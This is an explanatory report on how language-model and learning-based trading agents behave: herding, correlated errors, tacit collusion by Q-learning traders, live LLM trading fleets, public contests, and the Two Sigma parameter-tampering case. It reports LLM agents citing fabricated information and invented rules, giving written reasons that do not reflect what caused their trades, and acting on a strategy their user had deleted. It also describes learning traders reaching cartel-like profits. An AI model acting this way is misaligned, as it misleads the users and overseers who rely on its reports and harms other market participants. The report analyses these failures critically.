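### Whether language models follow the crowd

Wider use of language models could make crowding worse if the models imitate other traders. Hansen and Lee (2025), economists in the US Federal Reserve System, tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, replacing its 32 London finance professionals with language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro).

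In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The trader must say in advance whether to buy, sell or do nothing if the signal is good, and likewise if it is bad. Herding means making the same trade as most earlier traders, whichever signal arrives.

In one version, the price always reflects earlier trades correctly, so following the private signal is the best choice. The models did so in 61% of decisions on average, compared with 46% for the professionals. Individual models ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for Llama 3.

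In the other version, the price adjusts too slowly to earlier trades, so following the crowd is sometimes profitable. The table shows the results for this version, including those from an extra test in which Hansen and Lee (2026) told the models when herding was the best choice.

| Decision | Professionals | Language models | Language models told when to herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
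| Followed one signal, did nothing on the other | 20.1% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Other | 22.8% | 0% | 12.0% |

The models' independence in the middle column was partly a mistake. In one session, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if the earlier trades contained no information. The correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was the better choice after either signal.

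A profit-seeking firm would have good reason to correct this mistake. With the extra instructions, the models' average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95 in the experiment's currency. The share of decisions that offered a chance to profit from herding also rose, from 37% to 82%, probably because each imitated trade lengthened the run the next trader saw. The finding that language models herd less than people therefore applies to the models with basic instructions, and may not apply to the systems firms would build from them.

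In a conference discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu pointed out that nearly all the information available to AI is public, so it is unclear what a private signal would be in a real market. Liu also questioned whether the professionals' results, which date from 2009 or earlier, still describe human traders. The four models are old by late-2026 standards, and Hansen and Lee caution that future models may behave differently.

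### Whether they make the same trades without imitation

Models can also crowd into a trade without using data on each other's trades if they respond to the same news in the same way. Hansen and Lee's experiment gave each agent its own signal, so it could not measure this kind of crowding.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, showed seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. For each model, they removed the part of its orders explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and then measured how closely the rest matched across models. If the remaining parts have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N models is:

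(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Adding models shrinks only the first term. In the experiment, the variance was 0.021 with a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many were added. An unlimited number of such models would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

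Pairs of more capable models, as measured by general tests and chatbot rankings, placed more similar orders. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so a market of agents built on several companies' models may be less diverse than it looks. But the evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because the pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six. Similar orders also aren't necessarily bad, since the models may have been responding sensibly to the same information.

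Ross and colleagues tested how this similarity affects prices by simulating a market in which language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. In each run, all the language models were copies of the same one. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

The result reversed when every agent read commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. When the true value rose to 120, an agent that believed the commentary would have estimated it at 92 to 96 and sold at a price of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

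The simulation's design makes such a collapse likely. The commentary told agents to trade on the lower value, every agent read it in every round, and no better-informed trader could profit from the mistake. Real markets include people and models with other information, who would have a reason to buy. The simulation shows that copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time, but not how far prices would move as a result on a real exchange. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading, describes simultaneous selling by similar agents as plausible but notes a lack of studies on how large numbers of agents affect the market.

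### How learning traders can earn cartel profits

Traders can also affect each other by limiting how much they trade. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $1 more than its price, and each share either of them buys raises the price by 1 cent. Both pay the final price.

| Situation | Shares bought by each trader | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 33.3 and 33.3 | $11.11 and $11.11 |
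| Cartel | 25 and 25 | $12.50 and $12.50 |
| One trader cheats | 37.5 and 25 | $14.06 and $9.38 |

Two traders both earn more if they both buy less, but each can gain by cheating and buying more. A human cartel would need an agreement to hold back and a threat to punish cheats. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning programs could both hold back without an agreement.

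They simulated a market with two traders that knew the asset's value, others that traded at random, a market maker, and investors who responded only to the price. The two informed traders used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation, where a situation consisted of the last price, the last asset value and the current one. After each trade, it updated one entry:

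new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The programs chose orders at random at first and gradually switched to those with the highest estimates. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods. In a market with little random trading and many of the price-responsive investors, profits ended up about 10% above the competitive level, close to the 12.5% that a perfect cartel would gain in the example above.

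To find out what kept profits high, Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. Both programs then traded aggressively in the next period and lost money, which amounts to a punishment for cheating. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the programs could no longer detect aggressive trading, and the extra profit disappeared.

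With a lot of random trading, profits were also above the competitive level, but when one program cheated, the other didn't react. Dou and colleagues trace these profits to a learning error. If a large order loses money through bad luck, the program lowers its estimate of what orders of that size earn and avoids them, so the estimate stays too low. If a large order does well through good luck, the program repeats it and corrects the estimate. Over time this makes both programs too cautious, which happens to benefit them both.

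### Whether this is collusion, and whether it could happen live

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown argued that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the study rules out agreement, communication and intent. The objection concerns the label and possibly the law, but other investors get worse prices either way. In the study's simulations, when the programs made higher profits, liquidity was lower and prices were further from true value.

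*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) treated punishment of cheating as the test for collusion. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one trader to cheat in the copy, and compared the other trader's behavior in the two markets. Their Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, yet they never responded to cheating, and the trader that cheated gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Programs built to ignore future profits restrained their trading even more, although the threat of punishment could not deter them.

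This supports the learning-error explanation for that market. It doesn't refute the punishment result, because Tran and Yu's market lacks the price-responsive investors that Dou and colleagues found necessary for punishment. Hiding past prices could prevent punishment but wouldn't correct a learning error. Tran and Yu removed the error by also updating the estimates for orders the program had not placed.

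Cartel-like results can also come from a crude rule. Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to trade against copies of itself, and it learned to order a quantity exactly equal to the asset's value. At one level of market liquidity, this rule earned 15% more than competitive trading, which matched a cartel's profit within the margin of error. But the model placed the same orders when it traded alone. GPT-5.5, which had no special training, traded close to the competitive level.

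Learning to collude in a live market would also take a long time. The simulations by Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade per second during US market hours, that would take about 3 to 8,500 years, and the market would have to stay essentially the same throughout. More competitors would make it harder too. In the low-noise market, the programs' advantage shrank as their number rose from four to nine.

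Firms can avoid the wait by training in a simulated market, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do for trade execution. The program then adapts to its simulated rivals, but live rivals may behave differently. In the example with two traders, a program trained alongside a copy of itself might learn to buy 25 shares and earn $12.50. Against a live rival that buys 37.5 shares, the same order earns $9.38, a quarter less.

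## How language-model trading agents behave in live use

An LLM trading agent usually runs on a general-purpose language model that wasn't trained to trade. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, controls what goes into the prompt, which actions the model can take and which orders reach the market. Changing the harness can change the agent's trades even if the model stays the same.

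### One decision cycle

In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reproduces the record of one trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

1. A timer started a new cycle every two to three minutes.
2. The harness built a prompt from fixed instructions, recent prices, technical indicators and the state of the account. At 10:10 New York time on 19 October, Bitcoin stood at $107,982.50 and the account was worth $10,259.
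3. The model reasoned in writing and gave an answer in a set format. It chose to buy 0.62 Bitcoin with a leverage of 20, to take profit at $111,000 and to cut the loss at $106,361.
4. The harness turned the answer into an order, which filled at $108,026, or 4 basis points above the price in the prompt.
5. The harness stored the position and its exit plan and included both in the next prompt.

The leverage of 20 is relative to the roughly $3,350 set aside for this trade. The position was worth about $67,000, or 6.5 times the whole account, so a fall to the exit price would have cost about a tenth of the account. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the model received 443 prompts and held the position each time. Bitcoin then reached $111,000 and the position closed automatically, for a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

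Other harnesses let the model call tools, which are functions such as "buy" or "look up a price" that the software carries out. Many also check each order before sending it. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform whose software rejected orders for unlisted coins and orders that exceeded the account's balance, maximum trade size or slippage limit. These checks stop invalid orders but don't assess whether a valid order is a good trade.

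### How small changes to the prompt alter trading

Barton and colleagues work for DX Research Group (DXRG), the company that runs the platform. They tested 24 revisions of its prompt in about three weeks before the launch in February 2026. The prompt included a sentence stating that every trade cost 2.3% in fees. When this sentence was in the eighth paragraph, agents mentioned fees in 3% of their written reasoning. After the team moved it to the first paragraph, without changing its wording or the model, that share rose to 74%. The revised prompt also introduced numerical limits on trading, so the new position may not explain the entire increase.

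Many agents stopped trading because fees were so prominent. Fees were the leading reason in 32.5% of decisions to do nothing. That share fell below 10% once the prompt mentioned fees alongside the coins' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%.

Numbers in the prompt also had unintended effects. For each level of a five-point activity setting, the team specified a minimum share of cycles in which an agent should not trade. They meant this as loose guidance, but the model treated the figures as targets. Agents at the highest setting then traded less often than those at the middle setting (8.3% of cycles, compared with 10.7%). Replacing the numbers with comparative wording restored the intended order. Similarly, some agents that were allowed to put "up to 33%" of the account into a coin treated this as an instruction to hold exactly a third, and traded towards that share in every cycle.

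The order of facts in the prompt also affected trading. The platform periodically eliminated the least valuable coin and compensated its holders. When the prompt described the coin's price crash before the compensation, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. After the team put the compensation first, agents in the affected test group increased the share of capital they invested from 42.9% to 78.0%.

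A coin's name can influence whether a model chooses it. Barton and colleagues report another DXRG test in which researchers attached 383 different names to reconstructed market data in 18,560 model calls. The models chose coins named after animals more often than others, but their written explanations cited market data. An agent's stated reasons are therefore an unreliable guide to what caused a trade.

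A gradual change in the prompt can also cause a sudden change in behaviour. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) varied the strength of an instruction in small steps and asked models to choose between a share index fund and US government bonds. The choices of GPT-5.5 and the smaller Gemma-9B changed abruptly. This abruptness comes partly from the task, because a model that must pick one of two options cannot choose something in between. Trading agents often face the same kind of choice when they decide whether to buy.

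Nof1 also found in trial runs that the models were highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes in the prompt, so if a firm edits a prompt after testing, its test results may no longer apply.

### Two fleets of agents

The largest record of such agents comes from the same company. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, September 2026) covers two fleets of these agents. The first traded memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies named after jokes and internet trends. The second traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price, never expire and allow leverage.

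| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 8 June to 15 August 2026 |
| Accounts | 3,505, all with users' real money | 500 to 599 in total, mostly simulated |
| Assets | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Main model | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.7-plus |
| Decision cycles | 7.5 million | 231,638 |
| Trades | About 300,000 | 14,596 |
| Fee per trade | 2.3% | 0.045% to 0.145% |

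In both fleets, users set five sliders (trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification) and could add a written strategy. In the first fleet, only the agents could choose individual trades.

Neither fleet did well. In the first, 16.2% of accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about 49% of its money. Users as a group withdrew 92% of the currency they had deposited, so either large accounts lost proportionally less or a few accounts made large gains. The second fleet had lost $217,000 by 26 July at a uniform fee of 5.5 basis points per trade. It would have lost $148,000 without fees.

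In the four days to 15 August, the second fleet made money on 41% of its completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on Hyperliquid, the exchange whose prices the fleet used. Barton and colleagues drew that sample from a leaderboard, so its traders may have been better than average.

DXRG has a commercial interest in these findings, because it builds harnesses and the paper's main conclusion is that the harness matters more than the model. Outsiders can check the first fleet's trades on a public blockchain, but they can't check the second fleet's raw records. On the other hand, the paper reports heavy losses on the company's own platform and retracts three of its earlier results.

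The simulated accounts also traded under easier conditions than real ones. Their orders filled at the current market price with no slippage, and they paid no funding, the regular payment between buyers and sellers of perpetual futures. The simulator also liquidated positions about half as readily as the real exchange. The analysis pools these accounts with a small number of real ones.

### Which coins the agents bought

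Every prompt in the second fleet listed nine coins: the three largest gainers, the three largest losers and the three most traded. These nine accounted for 46.5% of purchases and short sales, but would have accounted for 8.9% if agents had chosen at random from all available coins.

Agents might have preferred these coins for their price movements rather than because they were on the list. Barton and colleagues tested this by comparing coins on either side of the list's cut-off. The third- and fourth-largest gainers usually have similar price movements, but only the third appeared in the prompt. Selection was higher by a factor of 1.75 just inside the cut-off, with an uncertainty interval from 1.49 to 2.06. This is the paper's strongest causal evidence, because the cut-off was arbitrary and coins just above and below it were otherwise alike.

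The list steered agents towards coins whose price moves had already ended. In the four hours before a trade, prices had moved an average of 136.5 basis points in the direction of the agent's bet. In the four hours after, they moved an average of 6.9 basis points against it, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In the first fleet, this tendency led many agents to buy the same coin at about the same time. On 1 March, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought a coin called FEET within one hour. The agents didn't communicate, but each purchase raised the trading volume and price momentum shown in later prompts. All the agents also used the same model, and earlier simulations had suggested that sharing a model could lead agents to make mistakes simultaneously.

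Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten accounts sold the same coin within ten minutes. Some of these clusters were just busy periods, since the fleet made 300,000 trades in 12 coins over 21 days, or about eight trades per coin every ten minutes on average. The most extreme case, with 438 sales of one coin and a median gap of 9.5 seconds between accounts, is less easily explained by busy trading.

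Nearly 93% of trades took place in five-minute windows in which some agents bought a coin while others sold it. One model can therefore produce opposing trades if accounts have different settings, strategies and holdings. Portfolios became more alike during the three weeks, though some of that would have happened anyway because coins were eliminated.

### How much risk they took

In the second fleet, each step on the five-point risk slider raised leverage by 0.425 on average. Moving the slider from 1 to 5 therefore added about 1.7, compared with a median leverage of 5. Stable differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. When users named a leverage in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely (rank correlation 0.84).

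That correlation fits poorly with Barton and colleagues' claim that the harness determines behaviour more than anything in the strategy text, since a precise written instruction evidently worked too. When the text demanded more trading than the activity slider implied, agents in the first fleet mostly followed the slider, while those in the second often followed the text and traded far more often than the slider implied. A user who moved a slider therefore couldn't know whether it would override the text.

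The agents did not adjust leverage to the volatility of what they traded. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six bands by volatility over the previous 24 hours.

| Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Ended in liquidation | Median return (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −10.6 |
| 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −34.3 |
| 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −44.5 |
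| 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −49.0 |
| 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −54.9 |
| 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −98.2 |

A position with a leverage of 5 loses all its capital if the price moves about 20% against it. In the calmest band, the standard deviation of a day's price change is about 1.5% (0.31% × √24), so a 20% move is about 13 standard deviations. In the most volatile band, the same move is only 2.3 standard deviations. The agents also tended to take larger positions in the more volatile markets, which added to the risk.

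Liquidations ended 3.2% of positions (205) but caused 74% of gross losses. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from momentum agents (which bet that recent price moves will continue) set to the maximum trading frequency. This group held about 11% of all positions, so about 18% of its positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the rest. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. Users chose these settings, so those who chose the maximum may have differed in other ways, and the comparison can't prove that a lower setting would have prevented their liquidations.

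DXRG tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation and state this distance before trading. The agents did so for 45% of new positions, but it didn't change the sizes they chose. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents complied mostly when they were about to make an aggressive trade. DXRG had proposed, but not tested, a software limit that reduces leverage when volatility rises. Such a limit would not depend on the model's compliance.

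### When they closed positions

Within 24 hours, 43.2% of the second fleet's positions had been up at least 300 basis points, but almost half of those ended in a loss. Only 13.3% kept half or more of their best gain.

Barton and colleagues compared the agents' results with those of a fixed rule that closed every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule improved the average result by 39.0 basis points per position, with an interval from 21.3 to 56.5. Most of the improvement came from the 205 positions that ended in liquidation under the agents. The rule improved these by an average of 717 basis points, which contributes 717 × 205 / 6,400 = 23 basis points to the average across all positions. The other 16 came from positions that were not liquidated.

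Automatic exits reduced the fleet's losses, but none of the 16 exit rules compared earned a reliable profit, and the best still lost 9.5 basis points per position. The 39-point improvement would probably be smaller in real accounts because the simulation had no slippage. When the market is falling fast, an order to close at a 2% loss often fills at a worse price.

The order also has to reach the exchange. During one 48-hour period, a software quota blocked the protective orders for 24 of 35 new positions. The model had supplied an exit plan in most cases, but the harness did not carry it out.

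### What they stored for later cycles

An instruction can remain in an agent's notes after the user has withdrawn it. One agent in the second fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and still cited the text three weeks later. Unlike a model's memory of past prices, which comes from training, these notes come from the agent's own activity. A new account starts without them, so a short test may never reveal the problem.

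Some agents also recorded income from funding payments on the simulated platform, which paid none. The harness regularly prompted the model to shorten its notes, but in 40% of cases they became longer. Agents that wrote more notes tended to earn less, with a correlation of −0.20. This doesn't show that the notes caused the losses, because losing agents may have had more to write about.

In tests before the first fleet's launch, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules that nobody had given the agent, such as "Rule A", partly because the model treated past decisions in the prompt as precedents. Barton and colleagues removed law-like wording from the prompt and stated that earlier decisions were only context, and the share fell to 3%. Fabrication rates in live trading were higher than that. Agents cited fabricated information in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later, and in 41% to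 54% of decisions to do nothing. The live measure may be broader than the test measure, but the 3% was not a safe estimate of fabrication in live use.

### Different answers to the same question

Developers can reduce the variation in a language model's answers by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its next word. At a temperature of 0, the model should always choose the most likely word.

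*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes trading repeatable. Six models traded Bitcoin once a day in a backtest of 2025, with five runs under the same setup at each of two temperatures. Every purchase used the whole account, and every sale closed the whole position. The table shows how often two runs chose the same action on the same day.

| Model | Agreement at temperature 0 | Agreement at temperature 0.7 |
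|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36–48% | 32–41% |

The high agreement figures partly reflect the fact that most models chose to hold on most days. If two unrelated runs each hold 80% of the time and split the rest evenly between buying and selling, they agree on 66% of days by chance. Small differences between runs also had large effects, since one extra purchase could put the whole account into Bitcoin for weeks. Even for GPT-5.2 at a temperature of 0, returns ranged from about +5% to −20%.

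Zhang and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature 0 to rounding differences in arithmetic and to some models routing text through different parts of the network. A firm that runs its own model can remove nearly all of this variation. In *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), a model on local hardware with deterministic software gave the same reply to over 99.8% of repeated prompts, in runs weeks apart. Firms that rent a model from its developer usually cannot control how the servers process their requests.

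Newer models may be somewhat more consistent, judging by related work. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) asked research agents whether returns in a dataset were predictable. For three recent models, two runs on the same data disagreed 12% to 20% of the time. The older Qwen3-32B gave three matching answers on only 15% to 45% of datasets.

A trading agent's results can vary less between runs than between periods. *EvolveTrade* (2026) ran each of its agents three times. A simple agent with GPT-5-mini had a Sharpe ratio of 1.55 in January 2025 (standard deviation between runs 0.14) and 5.88 in September (0.63). Repeated runs in only one of these months would have given a precise estimate for that month but a misleading one for the other.

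### Why consistent choices were not better ones

In June 2026, DXRG gave three models the same 416 trading situations from its second fleet and compared their choices with the best result achievable in each. All three fell short by almost the same amount, between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points. DXRG then removed the option of doing nothing and gave each model 280 situations three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its coin or direction between repeats in 35% of them, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%.

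The choices of all three models, including the much steadier one, ranked close to the middle of the available options, as random choices would. Consistency can't raise the average return if a model can't tell good trades from bad. A person who always bets on the same number at roulette loses as fast on average as someone who picks a new number each time.

The test covered only seven days, and forcing a trade probably made the models change their choices more than they would in normal use. It also measured average results, but consistency has other benefits. If an agent gives the same answer to the same input, an engineer can replay a bad trade to find its cause and more easily spot changes in behaviour after a software update. Consistency was expensive in this test, where running Claude Fable 5 through the 416 situations cost $203.61, compared with $8.25 for Qwen3.7-plus.

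### Contests with conflicting results

Public contests give very different impressions of how well language models trade. The table includes only results with new market data. Agent Market Arena and LiveTradeBench describe themselves as live but used simulated money.

| Contest | Market | Length | Profitable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first round | Cryptocurrency futures, real money | Just over two weeks | 2 of 6 |
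| Alpha Arena, later round | US technology shares, $10,000 per entry | Two weeks | 6 of 32 |
| Agent Market Arena | Two shares and two cryptocurrencies, simulated | Two months | 35 of 80 |
| LiveTradeBench | 15 US shares, simulated | 50 trading days | 21 of 21 |
| LiveTradeBench | Prediction markets, simulated | 50 trading days | 4 of 21 |

In Alpha Arena's first round, Qwen3-Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek gained $489, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. The other four models each lost between $3,081 and $6,267 of their $10,000. Trading costs contributed to these losses. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, almost a quarter of its loss, although Qwen3-Max won the round despite paying $1,654 in fees.

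In the later round, eight models each entered four contests with different instructions. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that together they lost about a third of their capital. The 32 results are far from independent, because the models traded similar shares. Grok 4.20 achieved the best result, in the contest that gave models information about their rivals' performance. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt.

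*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used Agent Market Arena to test four agent designs, each combined with five language models. Each agent traded Tesla, BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ethereum once a day in August and September 2025. Only 23 of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset earned more than holding the same asset, and none did so for Tesla, so the paper's own table doesn't support its conclusion that such agents consistently beat buying and holding. The most successful Tesla agent gained 40.8% while the share rose 46.9%, although the agent had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio (6.47 compared with 6.00).

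The method also favours the agents. Its return formula omits trading costs and counts holding as a zero return, even though an agent that holds keeps its current position under the rules.

Qian and colleagues found that the agent's design influenced results more than the language model did. Part of their evidence is that one design, HedgeFundAgent, had exactly the same return, volatility and drawdown with all five models on all four assets. They attribute this to its structure, in which 16 specialised agents report to two managers. But identical results more likely mean that the language model had no effect on the trades, perhaps because fixed rules or a software error determined them.

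*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models from August to October 2025 on US shares and on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. All 21 made money on shares, with gains of 1.8% to 6.3%, but the agents could hold only shares and cash, so a rising market would have lifted them all. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, and the worst lost 58%. How well a model did in one market was almost unrelated to how well it did in the other.

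Yu, Li and You tested whether the agents' decisions contained any information by replacing each day's portfolio with an older one. Returns on Polymarket fell by up to about 2 percentage points, so fresh decisions had some value there. For shares, a two-day-old portfolio did very slightly better than the current one.

The contests' results conflict less than they appear to, because the favourable ones come from simulations without fees or leverage, and mostly from assets that were rising in price. With real fees and leveraged positions, similar behaviour led to large losses.

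### What a few weeks can measure

A two-week contest measures trading skill even less reliably than a 50-day one, because the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio rises from about 2.2 to about 5. The ranking can also change quickly. If Alpha Arena's first round had ended on 27 October 2025, a week early, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek would each have returned about 100%. Nof1 itself warned that early successes might be luck.

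DXRG's records show that luck has a large effect on agents' results. Groups of agents with identical prompts had results that differed by about $3,500. In another comparison, two identical agents ran 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21. Agents that did well in one period were no more likely than others to do well in the next, with a rank correlation of 0.02. A contest with one account per model therefore can't distinguish luck from real differences between models.

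Repeated runs would help only partly. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, 35% of the variation in scores was between runs of the same model. Averaging ten runs removed most of that noise, but all ten faced the same market conditions.

Short contests measure behaviour much better than they measure profit, because every cycle adds an observation of how the agent behaves. A few days are enough to see that one model trades nine times as often as another, borrows more or rarely bets on falling prices. Some of these habits persist. Claude models mostly bet on rising prices in both rounds of Alpha Arena, although the assets and prompts were different. A firm could use a short trial with small sums to check whether an agent stays within its limits, overtrades or stops trading after a change to the prompt.

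All the contests and both fleets used models released before September 2026, and most of the contest models are more than a year old. More capable models may trade better, but general ability has so far been a poor guide to returns. In LiveTradeBench, the rank correlation between models' scores in a popular chatbot ranking and their returns was 0.05 for shares and −0.38 for prediction markets.

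## When the version that trades is not the version that was approved

A test result applies only to the version of the trading system that the firm tested. That version consists of code, parameters, settings, and data from price feeds and other sources. Parameters are numbers the model learned in training, such as the thresholds in XGBoost's decision trees, while settings are values that people choose, such as a leverage limit. An LLM trading agent also depends on its prompt, its stored notes and the exact version of the language model. A change to any of these can make the live system behave differently from the one that passed the tests.

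Teams often make such changes for good reasons. Yu and colleagues lowered the leverage of two methods before paper trading, and DXRG repeatedly revised its prompt before launch. Both teams knew what they had changed, but the danger is greater when the people who approved a system don't know that it has changed.

Machine learning makes this more likely, because most of a model's behaviour depends on its parameters. In the strategy with one signal, the code multiplies the signal by the estimated slope. Changing the slope from 0.2 to −0.2 reverses every trade without changing the code. A neural network has thousands or billions of such parameters, so a firm that locks the code but not the parameters has done little to prevent the model's behaviour from changing.

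### Open parameters at Two Sigma

This happened at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades with quantitative models. According to a January 2025 SEC order, the firm locked the code of its approved models. But the parameters of some machine-learning models were too large for the secure file, so the firm kept them in a separate database that many staff could edit. Employees pointed out the weakness in 2019, but ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports that, according to the SEC, the firm waited four years to address it.

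Between November 2021 and August 2023, one modeller at Two Sigma changed parameters in 14 models that were already trading. As a result, some funds gained over $400 million and others lost about $165 million. The firm repaid the losses and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

In 2022, while this was going on, the firm introduced a procedure for recording parameter changes in tickets, the short entries that software teams use to track their work, but it did not require anyone to review the changes. A ticket can record a parameter's old and new values, but not how the change affects the model's forecasts. To learn that, a second person would have to run both versions on the same data and compare the results. A ticket also depends on the honesty of the person who writes it, and it can't prevent a change if staff can still edit the database directly.

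The firm's overall profit would not have exposed the problem either, since the gains exceeded the losses by more than $235 million. The changes were still harmful, because some clients gained while others lost, and all of them held positions that nobody had approved.

### How one parameter changes the size of a trade

The modeller's changes included setting a decorrelation parameter to zero. A firm with many models adds their forecasts together, and a new model is useful only if it contributes something the others lack. The decorrelation parameter controls how much of the overlap to remove. Two Sigma's own formula may be more complicated, but a simple version is:

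adjusted forecast = raw forecast − d × overlap with existing forecasts

With d at 1, only the new information remains. With d at 0, the firm counts the shared part twice.

Suppose the overlap is 0.8 times the existing forecast, and the firm holds $1 million of a stock for each 1% of total predicted return. The table shows the effect on three stocks, where a negative position is a bet that the stock's price will fall.

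| Stock | Existing forecast | New model's raw forecast | Overlap | Position with d = 1 | Position with d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50% | 0.46% | 0.40% | $560,000 | $960,000 |
| B | −0.20% | 0.10% | −0.16% | $60,000 | −$100,000 |
| C | 0% | 0.10% | 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 |

For stock A, the new model should add only 0.06 percentage points to the existing forecast. Without the adjustment it adds 0.46, and the position grows by 71%. For stock B, the trade changes direction. Stock C is unaffected because the existing models make no forecast for it. Setting d to zero therefore enlarges the portfolio and also moves money towards the bets the firm was already making, which leaves the firm more exposed if those bets fail.

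The same change can make a modeller look more skilled. In the example, the new model's apparent contribution to stock A is almost eight times its real one. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) says this was the purpose of the changes made by the modeller Jian Wu. It alleges that he presented his forecasts as unique when they effectively replicated those of other Two Sigma models. Two Sigma then traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

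### Wu's reply and the court cases

Wu identified himself as the employee in a December 2023 court petition seeking the names of colleagues who had spoken to investors and journalists. He blamed any losses on Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. He also said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval.

The first part of this reply is close to what the SEC later found about the firm. Weak controls made the changes possible, but they don't settle whether Wu was honest about them. If his claim about common practice is true, other models at the firm may also have differed from their approved versions.

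In September 2025, the SEC sued Wu for fraud, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*). Prosecutors allege that the changes brought Wu about $23 million in pay for one year. By his own account, he had earned $2.8 million the year before. Prosecutors also allege that after the firm discovered the changes, he made more to hide them, which would be hard to explain if he had thought the practice was accepted.

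Each criminal charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. The SEC wants Wu to repay his gains, pay a penalty and stay out of the investment advice business. Prosecutors also want to seize his Manhattan apartment, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. There appear to be no public reports of an arrest, a plea or a judgment since then, so the claims about his motives remain allegations.

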